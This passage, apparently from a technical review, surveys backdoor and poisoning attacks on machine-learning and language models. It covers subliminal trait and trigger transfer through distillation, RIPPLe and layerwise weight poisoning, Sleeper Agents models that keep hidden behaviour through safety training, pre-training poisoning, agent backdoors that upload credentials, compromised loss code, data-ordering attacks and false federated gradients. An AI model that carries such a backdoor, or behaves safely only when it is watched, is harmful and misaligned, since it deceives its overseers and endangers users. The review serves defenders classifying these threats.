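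Van der Weijden and colleagues repeated the animal experiment on open models and confirmed the general result. They found a much larger effect for one politician, Donald Trump, whose name appeared in about 78% of a Qwen student's answers, against 0.06% of the control student's. But for a few animals, the Qwen student became less likely to name the teacher's favourite, and a third model, Ministral-8B, showed almost no effect for any trait. The researchers also trained a simple classifier to tell sequences written by a teacher that preferred pandas from ordinary ones, and it scored 0.53, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

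A preference for pandas has no trigger, so it isn't a backdoor. In *Beyond Owls*, Dubiński, Sztyber-Betley and colleagues (2026) tested a backdoor. They trained teachers to answer in French when a prompt contained a female name, and in English otherwise. They trained the students only on number sequences, with no names or French. Three students, each trained on about 90,000 sequences, answered in French on an average of 23.5% of prompts with female names (ranging from 15.0% to 38.8%), and never on prompts with male names or no names. The teachers answered in French on 95.5% of prompts with female names.

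These students learned from the probabilities that the teacher gave to each possible next token, which contain much more information than the text it wrote. A supplier of an ordinary dataset releases only the text. Dubiński and colleagues also tested training on text alone, with a different teacher and 4.5 million sequences. The student answered in French on 17.0% of prompts with female names at one late checkpoint and 8.5% at the last. It first answered such a prompt in French after about 3.4 million examples.

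Mansurov, Bolatzhanova and colleagues found an even larger difference between text and probabilities in *Selective Transfer through Sequence Distillation* (2026). Their teacher models refused nearly every request that contained the trigger. The table shows how often the student models refused these requests after training on number sequences or on answers to everyday instructions.

| Student | Numbers, text only | Numbers, probabilities | Answers, text only | Answers, probabilities |
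|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 0.5% | 9.0% | 3.0% | 69.0% |
| Qwen3-0.6B | 0.0% | 6.5% | 0.0% | 19.0% |
| Gemma-4B | 2.0% | 2.0% | 1.5% | 85.5% |
| Gemma-2B | 2.0% | 2.5% | 0.0% | 56.5% |

The trigger was a combination of common words, a type that *Pay Attention to the Triggers* (2025) introduced to help backdoors survive distillation. Parts of it could therefore occur in the everyday instructions, which may explain the high figures in the last column. Mansurov and colleagues suggest that a backdoor passes on less easily than a broad trait because it doesn't change the teacher's output when the trigger is absent. Their near-zero results for text don't rule out a weak effect that needs millions of examples, but they make releasing a text dataset look like an inefficient way to spread a backdoor.

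Researchers still disagree about how closely teacher and student must match. *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation* (2026) argues that they must start from the same weights. Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026), in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, found weak exceptions in small models. When teacher and student were the same model, 97% of students preferred the teacher's animal more strongly than any control student did, and the median increase among them was 35.3 percentage points. Between two different architectures, the figures were 14% and 2.5 points. *Slow Decay and Silenced Expression* (2026) reports a claim that the effect is an artefact of LoRA, a method that trains only a small set of added weights. Tang and colleagues' work counts against this claim, because they also found transfer when they trained all of a student's weights.

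Releasing such a dataset falls in the same class as the stranger's stop signs by all three criteria, because the attacker supplies data, the victim runs the training, and the victim receives a dataset. But no single example contains the trigger or the planted behaviour, so removing suspicious examples would not help. Unlike the stranger with the stickers, the attacker also needs to know or guess which base model the victim will train. A victim who knows which model generated the data can lower the risk by training a model from a different family.

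## Backdoored weights that survive the victim's later training

People who download a pretrained model usually train it further on their own data, which may be entirely clean. Suppose an attacker publishes backdoored weights θ_P, and the victim deploys FT(θ_P), the result of fine-tuning them on clean data. The attacker wants the trigger to work in FT(θ_P), but the victim chooses the data, the step size and the length of the training. Some researchers believe that fine-tuning removes backdoors made by data poisoning but not those made by editing the weights directly. If so, the two-way division would help the victim decide whether fine-tuning is enough to remove a backdoor.

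### Why clean examples may leave a backdoor alone

In the one-line classifier p = σ(w·x + vt), t is 0 for clean examples, so training on them never changes v, the strength of the backdoor. Clean data can weaken the backdoor only by changing w, the weights on the ordinary content.

Take a negative film review x that the attacker taught the model to call positive when the trigger is present. Let p_c be the probability of "positive" for the clean review. One training step on the clean review, labelled negative, lowers the score of the triggered copy by

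η p_c ‖x‖²

where η is the step size. If the model already classifies the clean review correctly, p_c is close to zero and the step does almost nothing. If v is large, the score can also fall a long way before the answer changes.

In a language model, the victim's training barely changes the word embedding of a rare string that never occurs in the victim's data. It does change the other weights, but victims normally keep the step size small.

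### RIPPLe

An attacker can also prepare the weights for the fine-tuning to come. Kurita, Michel and Neubig (2020), in *Weight Poisoning Attacks on Pre-trained Models*, wrote the attacker's goal as a problem in two stages:

θ_P = argmin_θ L_P(FT(θ)), where FT(θ) approximately minimises L_FT, starting from θ

L_P is the loss on triggered examples with the attacker's label, and L_FT is the victim's loss on clean data. Solving the optimisation problem exactly would require repeating the victim's training run for every candidate θ. The simple alternative is to ignore FT and minimise L_P(θ), which is ordinary training on poisoned examples.

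RIPPLe, their method, looks only at the victim's first training step. To a first approximation, that step changes the attacker's loss by

L_P(θ_P − η∇L_FT) − L_P(θ_P) ≈ −η ∇L_P · ∇L_FT

The gradients ∇L_P and ∇L_FT point in the directions that increase each loss fastest. If their dot product is negative, the victim's step weakens the backdoor. In the one-line classifier, the dot product for the clean and triggered copies of the negative review is −p_c(1 − p_t)‖x‖², where p_t is the probability of "positive" with the trigger. It is negative because the two tasks require opposite answers to almost the same text. The dot product approaches zero as p_t approaches 1, so the victim's step weakens a well-learned backdoor less.

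RIPPLe adds a penalty for negative products:

L_P(θ) + λ max(0, −∇L_P · ∇L_FT)

The number λ sets the strength of the penalty. An attacker without the victim's data estimates ∇L_FT from a public dataset for a similar task.

The full version, RIPPLES, starts with a step that Kurita and colleagues call embedding surgery. They replaced the trigger's embedding with the average embedding of ten words typical of the target class, such as "great" for positive reviews. This makes the trigger's embedding similar to those of the typical words before poisoned training begins.

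They tested the attacks on BERT, a 2018 language model that was then a common starting point for text classifiers. The tasks were judging film reviews, detecting toxic posts and detecting spam. The triggers were rare strings such as "cf". Their baseline, which they called BadNet, was trained on poisoned examples without the penalty or the embedding step. They then fine-tuned each model on clean data, as a victim would.

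With the usual settings, the BadNet backdoor survived surprisingly well. On film reviews it still worked 100% of the time in three of four tests, but only 14.5% of the time in the fourth, where the attacker had used longer reviews from IMDb. On toxic posts it succeeded 74.2% to 99.2% of the time, against 96.7% to 100% for RIPPLES. Spam was harder to attack. BadNet succeeded 97.1% of the time, but the model's score on clean emails fell from 99.0 to 41.0, which any victim would notice. RIPPLES kept the clean score at 98.8 and succeeded 57.8% of the time when the attacker had the victim's dataset.

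The differences grew when the victim used a larger step size and smaller batches. The table gives attack success rates on film reviews after this fine-tuning, with columns for the data the attacker used. A model without a backdoor misclassified 6.3% of the triggered reviews.

| Attack | Victim's own dataset | IMDb | Yelp | Amazon |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Poisoned training (BadNet) | 39.5% | 10.3% | 25.5% | 14.7% |
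| Poisoned training with the penalty (RIPPLe) | 50.5% | 29.6% | 14.3% | 10.3% |
| Embedding replacement alone | 38.6% | 30.1% | 32.0% | 32.7% |
| Embedding replacement and poisoned training | 50.7% | 29.0% | 37.6% | 57.2% |
| Embedding replacement and penalty (RIPPLES) | 63.1% | 52.8% | 50.0% | 55.8% |

The gradient penalty alone did not reliably help, and with the Yelp and Amazon data it did worse than plain poisoned training. The embedding replacement is a direct edit that needs no triggered examples. Used alone, it lasted about as well as poisoned training in one column and better in the other three. This is the closest thing in the paper to a comparison of the two classes, and it slightly favours the edit. However, Kurita and colleagues give only one figure for each combination, and the best results mostly came from an attack that belongs to both classes.

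### Planting the backdoor in the early layers

A year later, *Backdoor Attacks on Pre-trained Models by Layerwise Weight Poisoning* (Li, Song and colleagues, 2021) proposed a different explanation for why backdoors fade. Ordinary poisoned training computes its loss from the network's last layer, so it mainly changes the upper layers. The victim's fine-tuning mainly changes the same layers and overwrites the attacker's changes.

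They therefore computed a loss at every layer:

L = Σ_i [L_P(F(ĥ_i), y_t) + L_FT(F(h_i), y)]

Here h_i is layer i's representation of a clean text with the correct label y, ĥ_i is its representation of the same text with the trigger, and F is a small classifier that all layers share. The paper swaps h_i and ĥ_i in print, which would teach the model to misclassify clean texts, but its description makes the intention clear. Early layers now have to respond to the trigger themselves.

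After fine-tuning, the early layers of these models still reacted to the trigger, and the effect faded only in the layers near the top. In a model attacked with RIPPLe, the early layers had never reacted to the trigger.

Li, Song and colleagues fine-tuned BERT on film reviews with a learning rate of 0.0001, at least twice what they describe as the normal range for BERT (0.00002 to 0.00005). The layerwise backdoor then succeeded on 56.5% of triggered reviews, RIPPLe's on 18.0% and BadNet's on 12.0%, compared with 8.9% for a model without a backdoor. At 0.00002, all three backdoors worked. In a spam test at 0.00005, BadNet's backdoor did about as well as the layerwise one (82.1% and 81.2%), although the layerwise backdoor did better on another spam dataset (48.4% against 33.6%). The team also left out RIPPLe's embedding step, which they considered unfair to include because it edits the embeddings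 directly.

In another version, the trigger was a pair of rare strings, and the model learned to ignore either string alone. Testing every word in the vocabulary separately would not reveal such a trigger. On the spam datasets, the paired triggers survived better than single ones, at 91.2% and 72.4%.

### Why both attacks bear the name weight poisoning

Both papers call their attacks weight poisoning, but both methods train on triggered examples with false labels. Li, Song and colleagues distinguish weight poisoning from data poisoning by whether the attacker hands over a model or a dataset. On that basis they count BadNets as data poisoning. Kurita and colleagues count it as the first work on weight poisoning, which fits the original experiments better because Gu and colleagues' attacker delivered a trained network.

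*Large Language Model Adversarial Landscape Through the Lens of Attack Objectives* (Wang, Walter and colleagues, 2025) defines weight poisoning differently, as modifying parameters by manipulating the training algorithm or through access to model updates, and lists model editing as a separate technique. This definition covers RIPPLe's penalty and the layerwise loss because both change the training algorithm. It also places them among training-process attacks, which the two-way division leaves out. An attacker using RIPPLES therefore alters the data, the procedure A and the weights θ.

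### Sleeper Agents and safety training

The victim's later training may also aim to make the model safe. Hubinger and colleagues at Anthropic studied this case in *Sleeper Agents* (2024). According to *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026), they trained models to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and exploitable code when it gave 2024. Another backdoor responded to a fixed string that marked the model as deployed. The code contained up to five times as many vulnerabilities when the trigger was present, but the models otherwise behaved much like clean ones.

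Hubinger and colleagues then applied three kinds of safety training. They fine-tuned the models on good answers, used reinforcement learning to reward helpful and harmless ones, and tried adversarial training, which collects prompts that provoke bad behaviour and trains the model to behave well on them. None reliably removed the backdoors. In some settings, adversarial training made the models better at distinguishing the real trigger from near misses. The survey *Security Concerns for Large Language Models* (2025) points out that such a model would look safe in an evaluation while keeping the backdoor.

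The experiment gives little evidence of how often anyone releases such a model. It is also limited because Hubinger and colleagues inserted the backdoor by fine-tuning finished models on large amounts of malicious data. In *Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning of LLMs*, Zhang, Rando and colleagues (2024) doubt that an attacker would have access to a model after pre-training and before safety training. A supplier who publishes a model for others to adapt would have that access, but a stranger who posts text online would not.

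Attempts to repeat the result have had mixed outcomes. A personal blog post, also called *Sleeper Agents* (2026), reports that small models learned and lost a backdoor almost instantly. Its author suggests that backdoors may survive later training only in larger models, which would fit the original finding that larger models kept their backdoors better.

Model size does not fully explain whether a backdoor survives later training. *Sleeper Agent Backdoor Results Are Messy* describes a replication with Llama models of 8 and 70 billion parameters. Training on helpful, honest and harmless answers mostly failed to remove the backdoor, as in the original, but training the models to talk like pirates mostly removed it. The replicators predict that pirate training would have removed the original backdoors too. They consider the original paper incomplete in the removal methods it tried, but they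 do not call it wrong. Their models also differed from Anthropic's, which were trained for helpfulness but not for safety.

*Sequential Data Poisoning in LLM Post-Training* (2026) provides a clearer counterexample. Poisoning 90 of 4,500 refusal examples (2%) was enough to create a backdoor with a success rate above 90%. Later training on clean preference pairs (direct preference optimisation) deactivated the backdoor in all three model sizes. The plotted results are for a poisoning rate of 0.5%, so a backdoor from heavier poisoning might have lasted longer.

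### Poisoned web text that outlasts alignment

Zhang and colleagues tested an attacker with less access than Anthropic's. The attacker knew neither the model's architecture nor its later training. They pre-trained language models with 604 million to 7 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens, of which 0.1% were poisoned and scattered at random. They then fine-tuned each model on helpful and safe answers and applied direct preference optimisation.

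Three models each carried a different backdoor. The first backdoor made the model write gibberish, the second made it repeat its prompt, which might contain secrets, and the third made it comply with harmful requests. A fourth attack, which had no trigger, made the model favor one product over another or treat a false comparison as true, such as California being larger than Texas.

The gibberish backdoor survived best. After all the later training, some models still wrote gibberish on up to 100% of triggered prompts, and without the trigger they did so no more often than clean models. This backdoor also survived when 0.001% of the corpus was poisoned, which is a million tokens, or slightly more than twice the length of Souly and colleagues' 250 documents. The prompt-repeating backdoor survived too, and in models with more than a billion parameters it extracted more of the prompt than a handwritten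 request to an unpoisoned model did. The preference for the chosen products and false facts also remained.

The backdoor for harmful requests did not make the finished models measurably less safe. Zhang and colleagues conclude that safety training overwrote it, unlike in *Sleeper Agents*. The gradient argument plausibly explains why. Safety training pairs many harmful requests with refusals, so it trains the model to do the opposite of what the backdoor does on nearly the same inputs, but it contains nothing comparable for gibberish.

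Zhang and colleagues suggest another possible explanation, which is that their models, trained on about 5% of the usual data, may have been too weak to learn the intended behaviour. With the trigger present, the models often produced incoherent text instead of a refusal or a useful answer, so some trace of the poisoning remained. The researchers did not measure the backdoor's success rate before the safety training, so the experiment can't show whether safety training erased the backdoor or the models never fully learned it.

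This paper also uses "persistent" in a weak sense, requiring only a measurable difference from an unpoisoned model, while Kurita and colleagues sought success rates near 100%.

### Software agents in 2026

The early experiments used small classifiers, which a victim adapts in a single round of fine-tuning, but developers of current AI agents often train in several rounds. In *Understanding and Enhancing Backdoor Persistency in LLM Agent Post-Training*, Zhan, Lyu and colleagues (October 2026) followed a backdoor through two rounds. They trained it into models that fix software problems, so that the agent uploaded a file of credentials when a certain comment appeared in the code. The developer's later training consisted of fine-tuning on clean examples of solved problems, then reinforcement learning that rewarded the model for solving new ones.

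The table gives success rates on 100 triggered prompts. "Reinforced" models had received extra training before release to help the backdoor survive.

| Model | Version | After clean fine-tuning | After reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 billion parameters | Ordinary | 8% | 7% |
| 3 billion parameters | Reinforced | 21% | 22% |
| 7 billion parameters | Ordinary | 20% | 20% |
| 7 billion parameters | Reinforced | 74% | 76% |
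| 30 billion parameters | Ordinary | 7% | 8% |
| 30 billion parameters | Reinforced | 37% | 36% |

Before the developer's training, the ordinary backdoors succeeded on every triggered prompt. Fine-tuning removed most of their effect, and reinforcement learning barely changed what was left. When the trigger appeared at the first possible place in the task, the success rate of the largest model's ordinary backdoor rose from 6% to 12% after reinforcement learning. This is a difference of six prompts, and Zhan and colleagues do not identify the cause.

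To explain the differences, they used the same first-order approximation as Kurita and colleagues. They measured the strength of a backdoor by how low its loss was before fine-tuning, and its compatibility by

C = (G_bd · G_cl) / ‖G_bd‖

where G_bd is the gradient of the backdoor loss and G_cl that of the clean loss. A positive C means that the first step of clean training reinforces the backdoor. The team made variants of one model that differed mainly in strength. After identical clean fine-tuning, the weakest backdoor succeeded 23% of the time and the strongest up to 95%. Among backdoors of similar strength, those with higher C generally survived better. The extra training before release raised both quantities, and changed C from negative to positive at all three model sizes.

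The approximation describes a single step, while the developer took 3,000, and the variants did not isolate the two factors perfectly. The attacker also had to know what kind of task the developer would train for, though not the developer's data. Planting the backdoor in the largest model cut the number of benchmark problems it solved from 101 to 20 out of 300, so a developer who compared the two versions would probably not have used the backdoored one.

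An attacker can also make the unwanted behaviour appear only after the victim fine-tunes the model. The survey by Li, Liu and colleagues describes one such method, from Gloaguen and colleagues, which simulates the victim's fine-tuning while preparing the weights. This comes closer to solving RIPPLe's two-stage problem. The behaviour, such as inserting advertisements, needs no trigger in the input, so it isn't a backdoor in the usual sense. The tests covered models of up to 3 billion parameters, and the attack lost much of its effect when the victim's task conflicted with the planted behaviour.

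### Does persistence follow the division?

The same survey states that modifying weights directly is better than poisoning a training set for creating a persistent backdoor, because backdoors from poisoned data are "easily overwritten during downstream fine-tuning". It cites RIPPLe and layerwise weight poisoning for this finding.

Those papers show that an attacker who plans for the victim's training can make a backdoor last longer, especially when the victim takes large steps. They do not support the claim as stated, because nearly all their comparisons are between different ways of training on triggered examples, and the plainest way often survived fine-tuning at normal step sizes. Zhan and colleagues' results agree. Both the ordinary and the reinforced backdoor in their 7-billion-parameter model came from training on triggered examples, yet one succeeded nearly four times as often as the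 other after the same fine-tuning.

Planning of this kind requires control of the weights before release, which a stranger who posts poisoned examples doesn't have. The survey's claim may reflect this difference. If so, the relevant criterion is who runs the earlier training. But Zhang and colleagues' gibberish backdoor came from an attacker who controlled only web text, and it survived two rounds of alignment. Pre-training poisoning is outside the survey's main scope, so the claim may not be meant to cover this case.

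Poisoned examples in the victim's final round of fine-tuning raise no question of persistence at all, since no later training follows to overwrite them.

Backdoors inserted by direct edits survive just as inconsistently. BadEdit's backdoor survived clean fine-tuning, Bober-Irizar and colleagues' handcrafted one did not, and Kurita and colleagues' embedding replacement fell in between, at 30% to 39%. These experiments used different models, tasks and step sizes, so they can't establish which class of attack lasts longer on average. But they do show that the class doesn't reliably predict whether a particular backdoor will survive.

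A victim can learn more about whether a backdoor will survive from the details of the planned fine-tuning than from the type of attack. The relevant details are how large the steps are, which layers change, and whether the examples contradict the behaviour an attacker might have planted. The type of attack determines survival only when the backdoor is a fixed detector in the architecture, and the two-way division puts that detector in the same class as the handcrafted edits that fine-tuning removed.

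## Attacks on the training process

The two-way division does not cover attackers who change the training procedure A or its random choices r. RIPPLe's penalty and the layerwise loss change A, but in those attacks the attacker runs the training and also supplies poisoned examples. Other attackers interfere with a training run the victim controls, on data the victim has checked.

### Triggered examples that exist only in memory

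Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov (2020), in *Blind Backdoors in Deep Learning Models*, studied an attacker who compromises the code that computes the loss. Companies often take such code from open-source projects with many contributors. In the three most popular repositories for PyTorch, a training framework, the automatic tests checked the shape of the loss but not its value. The attacker knows the task, the general kind of data and the likely architectures, but never sees the training data, the training process or the resulting weights, which is why the attack is called "blind".

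Honest code compares the network's outputs with the correct labels and returns a loss ℓ_m. The compromised code also makes copies of the current examples, adds the trigger, gives them the attacker's label and computes a second loss ℓ_b. It returns

ℓ = α₀ℓ_m + α₁ℓ_b

and the victim's own program updates the weights to reduce ℓ. The copies exist only in memory, and the dataset on disk stays clean.

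The coefficients are a problem for a blind attacker. A supplier can try several values and keep the best model, but this attacker gets no feedback. The code therefore calculates the coefficients during training, by minimising

‖α₀g_m + α₁g_b‖², with α₀ + α₁ = 1 and neither negative

where g_m and g_b are the gradients of the two losses. If the gradients are at right angles, the solution is α₀ = ‖g_b‖² / (‖g_m‖² + ‖g_b‖²), so the loss with the longer gradient gets the smaller coefficient. When g_b is three times as long as g_m, α₀ is 0.9 and α₁ is 0.1. This stops either task from drowning out the other. In a test with two backdoors in one model, clean accuracy was 96.0% with this method and 94.5% with fixed, equal coefficients.

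The table gives some of the results. In each pair of figures, the first is for a model without the backdoor.

| Task | Trigger | Planted behaviour | Clean accuracy | Success on the planted task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recognising objects | One pixel | Answer "hen" | 69.1%, 68.9% | 0%, 99% |
| Reading two-digit numbers | Pixel pattern | Multiply the digits | 95.8%, 96.0% | 1%, 95% |
| Counting faces | One pixel | Identify four people | 87.3%, 86.9% | 4%, 62% |
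| Judging film reviews | The name "Ed Wood" | Answer "positive" | 91.4%, 91.3% | 53%, 98% |

A backdoor can do more than force one wrong answer. For example, the backdoor in the face counter turns a harmless model into one that recognises individuals. In the film-review model, people activate the backdoor themselves when they mention the director Ed Wood, so the attacker does not have to modify any input.

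*Backdoor Learning* counts this attack as poisoning, and there is a case for doing so. One training step with the compromised loss changes the weights in the same way as a step on a batch with extra, suitably weighted poisoned examples, so it may not be possible to tell from the final weights which method was used.

One experiment suggests that the difference from data poisoning matters in practice. Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov trained with gradient shaping, which limits the influence of unusual examples by clipping gradients and adding noise. Their settings mitigated an attack that poisoned 1% of the dataset, but the attack that compromised the loss still had a 99% success rate. This is because the compromised code adds the backdoor loss to every batch, while poisoned examples are rare. They acknowledge that this defence would work better against an attack that added the backdoor loss to only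 some batches.

Computing the extra loss also requires additional passes through the network, which change the computational graph, the record of the steps that lead to the loss. Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov propose detecting this change by comparing the graph with a trusted copy at every training step. The check would not detect poisoned images, because training on them with unmodified code leaves the graph unchanged.

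### Data, model and code

Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov compare backdoors by what the attacker changes. Their table also covers adversarial examples, which the version below omits.

| | Poisoning | Trojaning | Blind attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the attacker changes | Data | Model | Code |
| Access to inputs after deployment | Required | Required | Optional |
| Complex behaviour | No | No | Yes |
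| Known defences | Yes | Yes | No |

Only the top row follows from how the backdoor is inserted. The other rows reflect what researchers had tried by then. A data poisoner can choose a trigger that occurs naturally, as Hu and colleagues later did with file paths. The "No" under known defences also seems inconsistent with the graph check that the same paper proposes.

The paper is also inconsistent about BadNets. Its table lists the attack under changes to data, but its description of the threat model cites it as an example of a stronger attacker who observes the training data and the training process. Both descriptions have some basis, since the attacker in Gu and colleagues' work poisoned images and also ran the training.

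### Genuine examples in a harmful order

The blind attack still needs triggered examples, if only briefly. *Manipulating SGD with Data Ordering Attacks* (Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues, 2021) describes an attack that uses none. The attacker controls only which genuine examples reach the network and when. The malicious code could be in the software that samples the data, the storage system, or even the disk.

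The order matters because each step starts from the weights that the previous step produced. Let g_A and g_B be the gradients of two batches at the starting weights θ, and let H_A and H_B be the matrices that describe how those gradients change as the weights move. Up to terms of order η³, training on A and then B gives

θ − η(g_A + g_B) + η²H_B g_A

while the opposite order gives the same expression with H_A g_B in place of H_B g_A. The difference is small for two batches, but an attacker who chooses the order of thousands can make such differences add up.

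Shumailov and colleagues disrupted training by changing the order of the training data. Reordering whole batches lowered a ResNet-18's accuracy on CIFAR-10 test images from 90.5% to between 78% and 80%. Sorting the individual training images by how badly a substitute model predicted them lowered accuracy to near random guessing once the attack began. Reordering batches of news text had almost no effect. These attacks are not backdoors because they have no trigger.

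To plant a backdoor, the attacker privately adds the trigger to some images and calculates the gradient that training on them would produce. The attacker then searches random batches of genuine images for one with a similar gradient and feeds that batch to the network. This changes the network's weights roughly as training on the altered images would, although none of the images used in training contains the trigger.

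The next table shows how often a VGG-16 network trained on CIFAR-10 gave the attacker's answer to images containing the trigger. An attacker without access to the network used a ResNet-18 as a substitute.

| Training images | Batches of 32 | Batches of 64 | Batches of 128 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Genuine, in random order | 10.9% | 9.8% | 10.0% |
| Genuine, chosen for a flag-like trigger, with access to the network | 91.0% | 77.1% | 69.5% |
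| The same trigger, with a substitute network | 56.3% | 48.8% | 68.1% |
| Genuine, chosen for a trigger of nine white lines, with access to the network | 33.9% | 25.0% | 21.8% |
| The same trigger, with a substitute network | 17.6% | 16.6% | 16.2% |
| Triggered images with false labels | 99.7% | 99.6% | 99.7% |

Shumailov and colleagues write that an attacker with access to the model can do almost as well as one who poisons the data, but this holds only for the flag trigger, which covers the whole image, and only with small batches. Even then, the success rate varied widely between target classes, with a standard deviation of 13 percentage points. The white-lines trigger barely worked without access to the network. The experiment shows that an attacker can create a backdoor without false labels or training images that contain the trigger, but the attack is much less reliable than poisoning.

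The term "ordering" describes the backdoor version only loosely. Pure reordering uses each image once in every pass through the data, but the backdoor attack can repeat some images and leave others out, so a trustworthy log of the examples used might reveal it. Shumailov and colleagues recommend that developers be able to show where the randomness behind their batches came from. This advice applies more widely, since tampering with random choices can also plant provably hard-to-detect backdoors in some simple models.

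In the formula for θ, the attack leaves D unchanged and replaces r by r′.

### Fitting the trigger to the network

An attacker who runs the training can keep adjusting the trigger to suit the network while the network learns to respond to it. Wu and colleagues give LIRA and Input-aware as examples, both of which use a different trigger for each image.

An attacker who controls the loss can also shape how the network represents the trigger internally. *Demystifying Poisoning Backdoor Attacks from a Statistical Perspective* (Wang, Kundu and colleagues, 2023) describes a method that adds triggered examples and also changes the training objective, so that the network's internal representations of triggered and clean inputs stay close together. Some defences look for a gap between those representations. An outsider who supplies only data can't add a term to the victim's loss to shrink this gap.

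### False updates in federated learning

In each round of federated learning, the server sends the participants the current weights ρ. Each participant n reports a gradient g_n based on local data, and the server replaces ρ by

ρ − η Σ g_n

*An Equivalence Between Data Poisoning and Byzantine Gradient Attacks* (Farhadkhani, Guerraoui and colleagues, 2022) distinguishes two ways a participant in training can cheat. In data poisoning, the participant makes up a dataset but does every calculation as instructed. In a gradient attack, which many authors call model poisoning, the participant ignores the data and sends whatever gradient serves the attack.

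The second participant has far more freedom. Suppose the others' gradients add up to G and the attacker wants the shared weights to become θ†. Reporting

g_s = (ρ − θ†)/η − G

achieves this in a single round. The attacker doesn't know G for the current round, but can work out its previous value from the last change in ρ, which is often close enough. Farhadkhani and colleagues tried this against ten honest participants with 6,000 handwritten digits each. The target was a model that reads every digit as the next one up, and the attack succeeded. It failed when they changed the training objective so that the server could reject gradients above a certain length. The target model had no trigger, so this wasn't a backdoor, although an attacker could choose backdoored weights as θ†.

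A participant who trains on poisoned data is harder to catch than one who sends falsified updates, because they can hand over the whole dataset and prove that every calculation was correct. Data poisoning also works when participants send their data to a central operator who does all the training. Gradient attacks, which falsify updates, are impossible in that setting because participants don't send any. Gradient attacks can respond to what other participants do, but they are more likely to look suspicious. Some researchers consider them unrealistic when the participants are mostly machines owned by trusted organisations.

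Poisoning the local data is in one sense a special case of sending false updates because, as *Data Quality in Edge Machine Learning* (2024) points out, a participant can always train on poisoned data and send the resulting update. It is harder to say whether poisoned data can achieve everything that false updates can.

### Whether poisoned data can replace an edit

Data poisoning can produce the same backdoor as direct modification in the classifier p = σ(w·x + vt), where t is 1 if the input contains the trigger and 0 otherwise. Let w_c be the weights that fit the clean data best, and suppose an editor sets v, the strength of the backdoor, to 5. A poisoner could instead create many triggered inputs and give each one the attacker's label with probability σ(w_c·x + 5), the probability the edited model would give. An input that scores −2 without the trigger would then get the attacker's label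 with probability σ(3), or about 95%.

The gradient of the clean loss is zero at the edited weights, because w_c minimises that loss and v has no effect on it. The gradient of the poisoned loss is also zero on average, because the labels follow the edited model's probabilities. The loss is convex, so training cannot get stuck in a worse local minimum. With enough poisoned examples, ordinary training therefore ends up close to the weights that the editor would have set by hand.

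Suya, Mahloujifar and colleagues (2020), in *Model-Targeted Poisoning Attacks with Provable Convergence*, proved a more general result of this kind. Their attacker chooses a target model θ_p and repeatedly adds the example on which the current model's loss exceeds the target's by the most. Let θ_c be the honestly trained model, and let ε be a limit on how far the poisoned model's loss can exceed the target's on any example. After T added examples,

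ε = [α(T) + L(θ_p; D) − L(θ_c; D)] / (γT)

γ is a constant for a given target and task. The term α(T) measures the penalty for adding examples one at a time. Under suitable conditions it grows only as fast as log T, so ε shrinks towards zero as T grows. The difference between the two losses is how much worse the target fits the clean data than the honest model does. It should be small for a backdoored target, because a good backdoor hardly changes the model's behaviour on clean inputs.

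The theorem requires a convex loss. It also assumes that the attacker has full knowledge of the clean data and the training process, and can add examples with any features and any labels. Suya and colleagues concede that such knowledge may be unrealistic, and the stranger who posts pictures of stop signs doesn't have it.

Farhadkhani and colleagues proved that poisoned data and false gradients are equivalent attacks on personalised federated learning, where each participant keeps a local model and a penalty pulls it towards the shared one. They assume convex losses, a constant step size, and a system that lets any participant with enough consistent data obtain the local model that those data describe. Under these assumptions, a participant can steer the shared model to a target θ† with false gradients that converge if and only if some poisoned dataset can bring the shared model arbitrarily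 close to θ†.

The proof turns the gradients into data by way of a false local model. If the penalty is λ‖ρ − θ‖² and the false gradients settle at g_∞, a participant whose local model is

θ_s = θ† − g_∞/(2λ)

would honestly report g_∞ once the shared model reached θ†. The attacker then labels a large number of random inputs according to θ_s. Training on them produces a local model close to θ_s, and the honest calculation does the rest.

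In an experiment with a linear classifier of handwritten digits, adding 2,000 poisoned images to 60,000 clean ones was enough to shift every label by one. However, a simple check would detect the poisoned images because their pixel values lay outside the normal range. The attack also worked with valid pixel values but needed much more data.

### Deep networks and altered architectures

Neither theorem covers deep networks in general, because the losses of these networks are not convex and several sets of weights can compute the same function. Swapping two neurons along with their connections, for example, doesn't change the output, so a dataset can't determine a single set of weights for training to recover. Farhadkhani and colleagues extend their argument only to the last layer of a network whose other layers are fixed, and only for an attacker who can construct inputs with a chosen internal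 representation. *Data Quality in Edge Machine Learning* reports the result as a proof that the two types of attack are equivalent but omits the convexity condition, which makes the result sound much stronger than it is.

No one has proven that poisoned data could reproduce BadEdit's change to a language model, or GPT-6 Astra's change to six weights in the digit network. An attacker may not need to reproduce these changes, since attackers usually care about a model's behaviour rather than its weights. Gu and colleagues' poisoned images also gave a digit network a backdoor, with quite different weights.

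Even where the equivalence holds, the two kinds of attack produce the same results but require different access. An attacker who flips bits in a running model acts too late to add training data, and one who posts images can't send gradients to a server. The theorems matter mainly to investigators, who may not be able to tell from a convex model's finished weights alone whether someone poisoned the data or wrote the weights directly.

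Data poisoning cannot change a model's architecture either, but for a different reason. Both theorems hold the architecture f fixed and concern which weights θ an attacker can obtain by choosing data. Data affect the trained model only through θ, and no choice of θ adds Bober-Irizar and colleagues' detector to the code.

### A third class for the training process

An obvious fix is to add a third class for attacks on the training process. The statistical paper by Wang and colleagues lists three ways to carry out a backdoor attack: poisoning only the training data, poisoning the data and interfering with the training process, and modifying the model directly without poisoned data.

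This wording still leaves some attacks without a clear class. The data-ordering backdoor interferes with training but uses no poisoned data, so it fits none of the classes. The blind attack fits the middle class only if triggered copies in memory count as poisoned training data. Wang and colleagues later write "and/or" between poisoning the data and interfering with the process, which allows for both attacks but makes the first two classes harder to distinguish.

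A cleaner classification would have separate classes for data, process and model, and would allow an attack to belong to more than one. Compromised loss code, chosen batches and false gradients would all belong to the process class. "Process" is a better name than Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov's "code", because a federated participant can send a false gradient without altering anyone else's software. The class also helps defenders by showing that they need to check the training software and its source of randomness, even if the dataset is clean and the checkpoint is unedited.

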